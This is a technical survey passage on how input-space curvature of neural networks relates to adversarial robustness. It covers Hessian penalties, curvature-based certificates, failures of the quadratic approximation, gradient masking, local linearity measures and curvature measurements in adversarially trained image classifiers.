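Searching the whole ball for K takes too much computation during training, so Mustafa and colleagues instead penalise the Hessian norm at x and assume that f is roughly quadratic nearby. With this approximation, the guarantee no longer holds. In preliminary tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), adding the Hessian penalty to a gradient penalty improved accuracy under PGD, though on MNIST only for perturbations larger than about 4.

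A more recent approach keeps the curvature at x and adds an allowance for how fast it can change. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, bound the rise within a distance ε by

ε‖g‖ + ½νε² + (1/6)Lε³

where ν is the largest eigenvalue at x (or zero, if that is negative) and L limits how much the Hessian changes per unit of distance. Setting this equal to c gives another guaranteed distance. The table compares the methods on the logistic model with ‖w‖ = 1, where the curvature never exceeds 0.25 and L is 0.096.

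| True distance | Theorem, with curvature at x | Largest curvature anywhere | Curvature at x plus cubic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.34 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 7.78 | 2.25 | 3.20 |

The last two columns are true guarantees, and the cubic term makes the guarantee much less conservative. Computing L for a neural network is harder. Entesari and Fazlyab derive a layer-by-layer bound and test it on a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Their verifier splits the input region into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, it needed about 120,000 boxes, while a method that used only gradients and a curvature bound needed 908,000 and took three times as long. At a tolerance of 0.001, it still needed far fewer boxes but took only 4% less time.

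### Why the gradient term has to stay

The gradient term can't simply be dropped for a fully trained model. At a minimum over the parameters, the gradients average to zero over the training set, but the gradients for individual examples generally aren't zero. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that a published robustness guarantee mistakenly dropped the term on the grounds that training had reached a minimum.

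Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all at x = 1, two from class 1 and one from class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. For a class 1 point, moving x to 0.99 raises the loss by 0.00232, which is over 210 times what the curvature-only formula allows.

The omission also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images, and moved the last layer's input along the gradient by 0.1% of its length. In every case, the loss rose by more than the curvature-only formula allowed. The repaired guarantee has the same form as the theorem's lower bound, with a ν that holds everywhere. It applies to the last layer's inputs, so a guarantee for images also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change.

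### Certificates for trained networks

A robustness certificate is a distance within which no attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compute certificates from curvature for networks with smooth activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Use the weights to find numbers m < 0 and M > 0 such that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of the logit margin f lies between them, at every input.
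2. For a fixed number η, minimise ½‖δ‖² + ηf(x + δ) over δ. If η is between −1/M and −1/m, this function is convex, so gradient descent can find its minimum. The minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the decision boundary.
3. Choose the η that gives the largest minimum. If the minimising point lies exactly on the boundary, the certificate equals the true distance.

After training with a penalty on the curvature bound, the last condition held for 44% of MNIST test images with a two-layer network and 20% with a four-layer one. Without the penalty, it held for 2% and 0.01%.

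The curvature bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, so it becomes very loose as networks get deeper. In ordinarily trained networks, the average certificate was 0.485 with two layers but only 0.0045 with four. The penalty raised the four-layer figure more than 200-fold, to 1.05. Most of this increase probably reflects a tighter bound, because CROWN, a certificate that uses bounds on slopes, only doubled between the same two networks, from 0.20 to 0.41. That doubling still suggests some real gain in robustness.

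*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) replaces the numerical search with a closed formula. The formula is the theorem's lower bound, with the logit margin as the slack and, in place of ν, a limit on how fast the margin's gradient can change away from x. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained with a curvature penalty had 62.1% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly classified and proven to have no adversarial example within a given distance, was 52.1% at an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 and 29.2% at 108/255. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had 61.9% clean accuracy, but the method certified none of its images. Both distances are below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the clean accuracy is far below that of the larger networks in most adversarial training experiments.

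The same curvature limit can prove that an adversarial example exists. If the gradient is steep enough and can't change quickly, moving along it must cross the boundary. For another of the CIFAR-10 networks, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% accuracy at 36/255, and their proofs that adversarial examples exist showed that the true robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack lowered that upper limit to 48.46%, 1.3 points above the certified accuracy.

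Certificates based on slope alone are simpler. If the slope of f never exceeds L, no perturbation shorter than f(x)/L can change the answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with a billion parameters. A curvature certificate guarantees a larger distance when the slope at x is much lower than the steepest slope anywhere and the curvature limit is small enough to keep the slope low around x.

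The advantage is limited for randomised smoothing, which classifies an image by averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* that this averaging automatically limits curvature, and derive the best certificate that uses both the averaged probability and its gradient. If the true class has an averaged probability of 0.8 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the ordinary certificate has a radius of 0.84σ. Knowing that the gradient is exactly zero raises this to about 1.27σ, and any other gradient gives a smaller gain. A zero gradient doesn't rule out a nearby boundary, because the effects of wrong-class regions on opposite sides of the image can cancel in the gradient.

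Singla and Feizi also found that small sigmoid networks trained against PGD still had high curvature unless the training penalised curvature directly. The apparent conflict with the curvature view may come from how curvature was measured. For each pair of classes, Singla and Feizi took the largest eigenvalue of the logit margin's Hessian across all test images, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of the loss over images. A few images where the margin curves sharply could keep the maximum high even if adversarial training had flattened the loss around most of the others.

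## Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

The penalties and the distance theorem treat the loss around x as a quadratic built from g and H at x. This works if the perturbations are small, the loss is smooth, and the derivatives at x are a good guide to the loss further away. Ordinary networks and perturbation budgets can violate all three conditions.

### Small per pixel, but long overall

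The error of the quadratic expansion depends on the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation, which can be large even when each colour value changes only slightly. With a budget of 8/255 per value, the length can reach 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image. With a budget of 4/255, it can reach 6.1 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, because that image has 150,528 values.

If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the quadratic approximation is wrong by at most

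(1/6) L ‖δ‖³

If the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant L, the quadratic approximation's error for a perturbation δ is at most L‖δ‖₂³/6. This bound is 0.02L at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 0.88L for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and about 38L for ImageNet at 4/255. Trusting the approximation therefore requires an upper limit on L that holds across the whole budget. Such limits exist for small networks, like the quadrotor controller that Entesari and Fazlyab verified, but they are much harder to get for a large image classifier.

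How small a perturbation must be for the approximation to hold also depends on the model. In the linear logistic model, the curvature grows with the square of ‖w‖ and L grows with its cube, so ε‖w‖, the amount by which the adversary can change the margin, must be small.

High dimension also loosens the upper bound that Ma and colleagues got by replacing the ℓ∞ budget with an enclosing ℓ2 ball. On a network trained with their penalty, PGD reached a loss of 7.0 within the ℓ∞ budget and 20.15 within the ball. Their upper bound therefore covers many perturbations that the adversary can't use.

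### Bending at the kinks

Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a ReLU network divides the input space into regions in which the logits are exactly linear functions of the image. Inside a region, the Hessian of every logit is zero. The logits bend only at the borders between regions, where the gradient jumps and the second derivative does not exist.

A function can have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere and still be far from linear. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) gives the example of a staircase that steps up at 1 and again at 2, and uses it to show that a ReLU network's loss can be non-convex even though H has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input.

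Suppose that the logit margin along some direction is 4 at x, falls with a slope of 1 over a distance of 0.1, and then falls with a slope of 50. Extrapolating from the derivatives at x gives a distance of 4 to the decision boundary, but the true distance is 0.1 + 3.9/50 = 0.178. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the linear function at x gives the true distance if it reaches the decision boundary before the edge of its region. Otherwise the nearest adversarial example may lie outside the region, and the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, which is 0.1 in this example.

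Replacing the ReLU with the softplus function, ln(1 + exp(βt))/β, smooths the kinks, and the softplus gets closer to a ReLU as β increases. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses softplus with β = 1 because its method needs a smooth loss. With a large β, the second derivatives exist but aren't much more informative. At β = 1,000, the second derivative of the softplus is 250 at zero and almost zero a short distance away, so the curvature at x depends on whether x is at a bend.

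Kinks also cause trouble when training uses the penalty directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained three versions of a 50-layer ImageNet network that differed only in activation function. With a gradient penalty, the ReLU version had 6.82% robust accuracy at 4/255, while the two versions with smooth activations had about 30%. Adversarial training gave between 31.6% and 33.4% for all three, so ReLUs don't rule out robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty isn't differentiable in a ReLU network, so gradient descent may fail to reduce it. One likely problem is that moving a kink closer to x doesn't change the slopes of the logits at x until the kink gets there, so the penalty does little to keep kinks away.

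### Two sources of curvature

The loss can be curved even where the logits are linear, because softmax and cross-entropy are curved themselves. To separate the two sources, let J be the Jacobian of the logits, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the logits z₁, z₂ and so on. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let y have a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Then

g = Jᵀ(p − y)

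and differentiating once more gives

H = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first part of H is called the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second part contains the logits' own curvature, and in a ReLU network it is zero away from the kinks. The Gauss-Newton part has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are classes, so in a CIFAR-10 ReLU network at least 3,062 of the 3,072 eigenvalues of H are zero.

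The Gauss-Newton part shrinks when J does. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) shows that the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is at most ½, which it reaches when two classes have probability ½ each. The largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part is therefore at most ½‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the most that a step of length 1 could change the logits if they were linear. Halving J with the probabilities fixed halves the gradient and divides this part of the curvature by four.

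Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2, and that along one direction the margin has slope −4 and second derivative −10. The Gauss-Newton part contributes 1.68 to the curvature of the loss and the margin's own curvature contributes 1.19, for a total of 2.87. If the slope halves to −2 and the second derivative stays the same, the total falls to 1.61. Someone who measured only the loss might mistake this 44% drop for the network becoming more linear.

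Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, observed something similar in 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100. Penalizing only the gradient reduced its average norm from 19.7 to 8.9, and the average Hessian norm also fell, from about 6,060 to 780. They suggest that the Gauss-Newton part is partly responsible. If the probabilities had stayed the same and J had shrunk as much as the gradient, that part would have fallen by a factor of about 5, while the measured Hessian norm fell by a factor of almost 8. Curvature can also fall without the gradient shrinking. An architecture they designed for low curvature had a Hessian norm of about 1,140 and a slightly larger gradient than the standard network.

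To compare networks with different gradients, Srinivas and colleagues divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm and call the result normalised curvature. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change it, but shrinking the logits can. In the linear logistic model, for example, normalised curvature equals p‖w‖, where p is the probability of the true class, so it falls when w shrinks. A low value is therefore only partial evidence that the network itself is less curved.

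The formula for H also helps explain when the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a ReLU network gives one class a probability close to 1 and there are many classes, H has nearly rank one and its top eigenvector is nearly parallel to g. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.99 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the largest eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ is 9.9 times each of the other non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvector is parallel to p − y.

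Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, well below 1. Ten classes may be too few for the theorem to be accurate, and their method measures curvature over a finite distance, so it includes the effect of kinks that the formula leaves out.

### When the model is too confident

Even when a model is smooth, the derivatives of its loss at x can be almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. For example, a linear logistic model might have a margin of 20 and a margin gradient of length 100, under an ℓ2 budget of 0.3. The model gives the wrong class a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, so at x the loss has a slope of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and a curvature of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The gradient term predicts a rise of 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the curvature term adds 9 × 10⁻⁷, for a total of about 10⁻⁶. The loss can actually rise by about 10, because a perturbation within the budget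 can lower the margin by 30, to −10.

The adversary can reduce the margin by 30, from 20 to −10, which raises the loss to 10. The quadratic approximation underestimates this loss by a factor of ten million. It also gives a distance of 259 to the decision boundary, when the true distance is 0.2.

Adding higher-order terms wouldn't fix this. The Taylor series of ln(1 + exp(−m)) around a margin of 20 converges only if the margin changes by less than √(20² + π²), or about 20.2, and here it changes by 30. In general, if the model is confident, the series stops converging just past the decision boundary.

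Multiplying the logits by a constant is enough to make the quadratic approximation fail. A model with a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of 10 has the same boundary at distance 0.2, and the approximation works reasonably well for it. At ε = 0.3, the predicted rise in loss is 0.83 and the true rise is 1.19. Multiplying this model's logits by ten produces the model with a margin of 20, for which the approximation fails, even though the two models classify every input identically.

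The usual version of defensive distillation masks gradients by saturating the softmax. It divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax during training, then sets T back to 1 for use. As *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains, this makes the inputs to the softmax T times larger, so the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but an attack that used only their predicted labels still succeeded. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already concluded that a distilled network is no more secure than an ordinary one.

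Training on a penalty computed at x can produce the same effect by accident, because higher confidence lowers the penalty without moving the decision boundary. When Ma and colleagues computed their second-order penalty at the clean image, the trained network gave its chosen class an average probability of 99.99% on test images, compared with 70% for an adversarially trained network. To fix this, they first took a single PGD step using half the perturbation budget, then computed the penalty at the resulting point, where the model is usually less certain.

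This helped, but the network's average confidence was still 97.7%. At 8/255, its accuracy was 53.4% under APGD maximising cross-entropy and 18.25% under APGD maximising a difference between logits. An adversarially trained network had 41.6% and 39.0% accuracy under the same two attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest that their network may partly rely on gradient masking, or may have overfitted to attacks that use cross-entropy. They point out that masking can't be the whole explanation, because attacks that don't use gradients still failed on many images.

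Saturation probably also explains an observation that Srinivas and colleagues left unexplained. They found gradient and Hessian norms more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while normalised curvature differed by only about 2.5% in the standard network. In the logistic model, the gradient norm is (1 − p)‖w‖ and the curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖². Both contain the factor 1 − p, which is tiny for training images the model has fitted. Normalised curvature divides the curvature by the gradient norm, so this factor cancels. If this is right, curvature measured on training images can be low mainly because the model is more confident on them.

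### Comparing gradients a finite distance apart

One way to include what happens further from x is to measure how much the gradient changes over a distance h in a direction z of length 1:

( ∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x) ) / h

As h goes to zero, the change in the gradient divided by h becomes Hz. For larger h, it is the average of Hz along the segment from x to x + hz, including any jumps in the gradient at kinks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not let h go to zero. They argue that an attacker moves within a neighbourhood of x, so very local variations in the gradient may be irrelevant, and note that the logit Hessian of a ReLU network is zero.

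For the margin whose slope changes from −1 to −50 at a distance of 0.1, the measured curvature is 0 at h = 0.05 and −163 at h = 0.3. The table shows the same measurement for the loss of the overconfident linear model, with z pointing towards the boundary.

| h | Margin at x + hz | Measured curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as h goes to 0 | 20 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.045 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 250 |
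| 0.3 | −10 | 333 |
| 1 | −80 | 100 |

The result depends heavily on h, so curvature figures from two papers are comparable only if both used similar values of h. A sensible h is close to the length of the perturbations being studied. The method also compares only two gradients, so it would miss a bump in the loss if the slope were the same at both ends of the segment.

### The local linearity measure

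Qin and colleagues instead look for the point within the budget where the linear approximation is worst:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ |

This needs no second derivatives, only a gradient at x. It leads to a bound on the change in loss for every δ within the budget:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

The proof adds and subtracts g·δ:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ ]

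The bound follows from the triangle inequality, because the size of the bracket is at most γ by definition. Unlike the quadratic formula, it has no error term. Taking the worst δ on the right-hand side shows that the adversarial loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖ + γ. For the overconfident model, ε‖g‖ is nearly zero and γ is 10, so the bound covers the whole rise. Finlay and Oberman's linearisation error ω is similar, but it has to hold for all images and counts only cases where the loss is above the linear approximation.

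A small γ also limits gradient masking. Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM takes the step that maximises g·δ, so the loss it reaches is at least ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. The true maximum is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. This single step therefore comes within 2γ of the maximum, which is the most a longer attack could gain. A large γ doesn't necessarily mean that the model is vulnerable, because γ is also large when the loss falls far below its linear approximation, which doesn't help an attacker. The earlier loss that changes by δ − 5δ² has γ = 0.45 at ε = 0.3, but it never rises by more than 0.05.

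In practice γ has the same difficulty as the adversarial loss, since finding it requires a maximisation over δ. Qin and colleagues use 50 steps of PGD, which can only give a lower estimate. Their average values ranged from around 0.1 to around 10, depending on how they trained the network. (Gradient alignment, a cheaper measure, compares the gradient's direction at x with its direction at a random point nearby.)

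### Why a linear loss can force a small gradient

Qin and colleagues also show that for cross-entropy, a small γ often forces the gradient term to be small:

|g·δ| ≤ √( (2/p)(γ + |e|) )

Here p is the probability of the true class, and e is the error from approximating the loss with g and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The Hessian decomposition gives a short proof. Let Δz = Jδ be the change in the logits that the Jacobian predicts. The Gauss-Newton term δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ is the variance of the entries of Δz, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The gradient term g·δ is the weighted mean of these entries minus the entry for the true class. The variance is at least p(g·δ)², the contribution from the true class. The curvature term is half the variance and can't exceed γ + |e|, so rearranging gives the result.

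If the logits are close to linear, cross-entropy can't have a large gradient at a correctly classified image without also curving there. With p close to 1, a negligible e and γ = 0.01, the gradient term is at most about 0.14. This is one way reducing curvature might keep the gradient small during training.

The result has two gaps. First, the bound is useless when the model is badly wrong, because p is then tiny. For example, once the overconfident model's margin has fallen to −10, its loss is almost linear, with a slope of 100. Second, e can be large if the logits bend, or even with linear logits if the model is confident enough. At the original image, where the overconfident model's margin is 20, e is almost exactly 10 because the Gauss-Newton matrix is as uninformative there as the Hessian.

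### Other meanings of curvature

The decision boundary has a curvature of its own, which is different from that of the loss. For the overconfident linear model, the curvature of the loss reaches 2,500 at the boundary, but the boundary is a flat plane. More generally, if the boundary is where the margin f equals zero, its curvature along a direction v of length 1 within the boundary has size

|vᵀ∇²f v| / ‖∇f‖

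Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, so the boundary stays the same, but the curvature of the loss can change enormously. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that adversarial training flattens both the boundary and the loss. They measure eigenvalues only for the loss. For the boundary, they show cross-sections in planes spanned by its normal and a random direction.

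Some vision research uses "curvature" to mean how much a path through a network's internal representations bends. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (2023), Harrington, DuTell and colleagues feed a video to a network frame by frame and record the activations of one layer. They subtract each frame's activations from the next frame's, measure the angle between successive differences, and average the angles over the video. In their tests, adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones.

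This fits the idea that adversarial training makes networks smoother, but it isn't direct evidence about the curvature of the loss. The measure doesn't involve labels or second derivatives, and even a linear layer can change it. For example, if two successive differences are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the angle between them is 45°. A layer that multiplies the second coordinate by ten turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10) and increases the angle to 84°, although the layer has no curvature.

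## Curvature measured in adversarially trained networks

The best-known measurements of how adversarial training changes the loss compare the same network before and after that training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 18-layer networks normally trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN and fine-tuned them on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN.

They chose fine-tuning over training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. Two networks trained from scratch can differ for many reasons, but here the fine-tuned network starts from the original network's weights. The control is imperfect because the fine-tuned network also had more training. A third network given the same extra training on clean or randomly perturbed images would have shown how much the extra training mattered.

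The adversarial examples came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear to look for the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary instead of maximising the loss within a limit on perturbation size, so the fine-tuning only approximates the min-max problem.

### Curvature profiles

For each of 100 random test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues of H from gradients at points a finite distance apart. They sorted the eigenvalues by size and averaged them over the images to get a curvature profile, which has 3,072 values for these datasets.

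In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and nearly all the others were close to zero. Fine-tuning shrank the large ones considerably on both datasets. The researchers later had to clip the original network's values to fit the CIFAR-10 profiles on a single graph.

The softmax partly explains why so few eigenvalues are large, since the Gauss-Newton part of H has no more non-zero eigenvalues than there are classes. But the logits also seem to bend in only a few directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the decision boundaries of two small CIFAR-10 networks near 1,000 validation images, and found them almost flat in the large majority of directions. The softmax can't explain this flatness, since it doesn't affect where the boundary lies. The most curved directions looked like small, localised edge detectors, and many images shared them.

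A lower curvature profile could mean that the logits became straighter or just that their slopes shrank. A change in confidence is a less likely explanation, because adversarially trained networks are usually less confident, and lower confidence by itself increases the curvature at x.

### The gap between weak and strong attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked both versions of the CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 4/255. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

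| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| DeepFool | 11.0 | 57.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5 | 57.2 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2 | 56.9 |

If every entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the perturbation budget, PGD moves toward the same corner that FGSM reaches in one step, so the extra steps gain nothing. Twenty steps of PGD lowered accuracy by 37.8 points more than FGSM did on the original network, but by only 4.1 points more on the fine-tuned network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust but also easier to fool, in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as a complex one.

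A wide gap is good evidence that the loss isn't linear within the budget. A narrow gap is weaker evidence that it is, because FGSM can still find the maximum of a curved loss if the signs of the gradient stay the same. For the function 3a + 4b + 3a² + 4ab + 3b², FGSM finds the exact maximum even though the curvature is 10 in one direction. Gradient masking can also narrow the gap by making both attacks fail.

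The gap also depends on the budget. At 8/255, twice the budget in the table, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained from scratch was still 10 points less accurate against PGD than against FGSM.

Qin and colleagues also found that a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 from 54.43% to 48.79%. The weaker attack was untargeted and pursued whichever wrong class had the highest logit at each step, while the stronger one tried every wrong class separately. They suggest that ordinary adversarial training may leave some gradient masking.

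That is possible, but even linear logits can produce such a drop. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1. Class A's logit minus the true class's is −1 + 0.5δ, and for class B the difference is −2 − 3δ. The network misclassifies the input when either difference is positive. At δ = 0, class A's logit is closer to the true class's, so an untargeted attack starting there moves to δ = 1 and fails. An attack aimed at B moves to δ = −1, where B's difference is 1, and succeeds.

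### How strong the training attack has to be

Qin and colleagues also measured linearity more directly, using γ, the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. They trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with five different numbers of PGD steps, and tracked γ on the training images. The table gives both accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured against the attack that tries every wrong class.

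| PGD steps in training | Rough size of γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

FGSM is guaranteed to reach a loss within 0.2 of the maximum when γ is 0.1, but the same guarantee is useless when γ is 10.

Training on perturbed images therefore flattens the loss only if the attack solves the inner maximisation reasonably well. If the attack takes only one or two steps, the network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that the attack misses the high points, instead of removing them. Four steps were enough to prevent this here, and going from four to sixteen added only 0.23 points of robust accuracy.

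On test images, γ was also much higher after training with two steps than after training with twenty, so the difference isn't limited to the training images, where high confidence can make the loss look flat.

These results show that γ and robustness change together, but the causation could run either way. By the triangle inequality,

γ ≤ (largest change in loss within the budget) + ε‖g‖₁

If the loss never changes by more than 0.5 within the budget and ε‖g‖₁ is also at most 0.5, then γ is at most 1. So a network whose loss stays low under every attack can't have a γ near 10 unless its gradient at x is very steep. Some of the fall in γ may therefore result from robustness. Testing whether low curvature causes robustness requires penalising curvature directly, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with CURE.

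### Evidence from the decision boundary

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the decision boundary, so the boundary's shape can help show whether the logits themselves became straighter. If the gradient of the logit margin shrinks but the margin's second derivatives don't, the boundary becomes more curved.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two CIFAR-10 networks, one with 50 layers and a larger one with 70. The adversarial training used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For the curvature measurements, the researchers used smooth activations. This avoids a problem described in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018), which is that the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary is either zero or undefined at every point.

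The adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries, both between pairs of test images and between test images and their adversarial examples. The flattening was strongest close to the images, and more pronounced in directions chosen by an attack than in random ones. A flatter boundary means that the second derivatives shrank by more than the gradient did, which suggests that adversarial training makes the logits more linear as well as less steep.

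The training method affected curvature much more than the architecture or clean accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues also report that earlier formulas for boundary curvature contained errors, but the corrected measurements agree with the earlier finding that flatter boundaries go with greater robustness. Unlike the networks in the fine-tuning experiment, the ones they compared were trained separately and did not share starting weights.

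They also measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The table shows the percentage accuracy after a step of ℓ2 length 0.25 in the first and tenth of these directions.

| Training | No perturbation | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
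| Ordinary | 95.25 | 1.91 | 10.48 |
| Adversarial | 90.83 | 79.93 | 90.83 |

An ordinary network is therefore vulnerable in many independent directions around the same image. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the image in all ten directions, not just the worst one.

### The parameter landscape gets rougher

Adversarial training has a very different effect on the landscape of the outer minimisation, which is the adversarial loss as a function of θ. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that larger perturbation budgets make this landscape harder to descend.

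One of their examples uses the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)) at x = 1. If θ is positive, the adversary raises x to 1 + ε, and if θ is negative, it lowers x to 1 − ε. The slope of the adversarial loss therefore jumps at θ = 0, from ½(1 − ε) to ½(1 + ε). For ε = 0.6, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. For ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough budget has the same effect on any linear classifier with three or more classes.

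For nonlinear models, they bound how much the parameter gradient can differ between two nearby settings of θ. The bound includes a term 2εL, where L limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. This term doesn't shrink as the two settings get closer, because the adversary may switch to a completely different perturbation between them. Such switches cause the kinks in the loss that complicated the use of Danskin's theorem.

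Liu and colleagues computed the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to θ for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks. The eigenvalues were larger for networks trained with larger budgets, even after correcting for the overall size of the loss. With a budget of 8/255, the parameters moved slowly away from their starting values, and the gradients were still large at the end of training.

They then moved θ a short distance each way along the top eigenvector and compared the resulting adversarial perturbations. The perturbations pointed in quite different directions, and the robust error rose sharply. Moving θ in a random direction had little effect on either. This supports their explanation that abrupt changes in the adversarial examples cause the sharpness.

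A simple remedy is to start with a perturbation budget of zero and increase it gradually. For the 18-layer network, increasing the budget linearly raised accuracy under the APGD attack from 42.7% to 44.3% and barely changed clean accuracy.

None of this contradicts the flattening in input space, because taking a maximum over δ can create kinks in the parameter landscape even when the loss itself is smooth.

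Flatness of the loss around the weights may still be useful. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) finds that adversarially trained networks with a flatter adversarial loss tend to keep more of their robustness on new images. It adds that flatness of the clean loss can't be expected to correlate with robustness. The link between activation functions and robustness may also involve flatness, since *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* describes the harm from strongly curved activations as sharper minima.

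### Linking the two kinds of curvature

The input and weight landscapes are different, but the network's structure links them. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and let v be the gradient of a logit with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the input is Wᵀv, whose norm is at most ‖W‖‖v‖. The gradient with respect to W is vxᵀ, whose norm is ‖v‖‖x‖. So the input gradient is at most ‖W‖/‖x‖ times as large as the weight gradient. A logit that barely responds to changes in the first-layer weights can't respond strongly to changes in the input, unless those weights are large compared with the input.

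Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, use an extension of this argument to all layers. For the squared-error loss, it gives

average λmax(Gₓ) ≤ (1/c) · average trace(G_θ)

where Gₓ and G_θ are the Gauss-Newton matrices for the input and the parameters, and c depends on the size of the weights and activations. They combine this with an earlier result that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, close to a stable minimum, keeps trace(G_θ) below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. A higher learning rate therefore lowers the upper limit on input curvature, provided that c doesn't fall.

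A lower limit doesn't guarantee lower curvature, so this is a tendency at best. Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail early in training or with optimisers that adapt their step sizes. They expect cross-entropy to behave similarly but derive the bound only for squared error.

Their experiments used a small ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how much a bounded perturbation could change the direction of the input gradient, on a scale from 0 to about 2, as a proxy for input curvature.

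| Training | 50-layer convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Adversarial training made the gradient's direction more stable in both architectures, but the transformer had much less room for improvement. The convolutional network's results also varied widely, by ±0.5 for ordinary training and ±0.3 for adversarial training.

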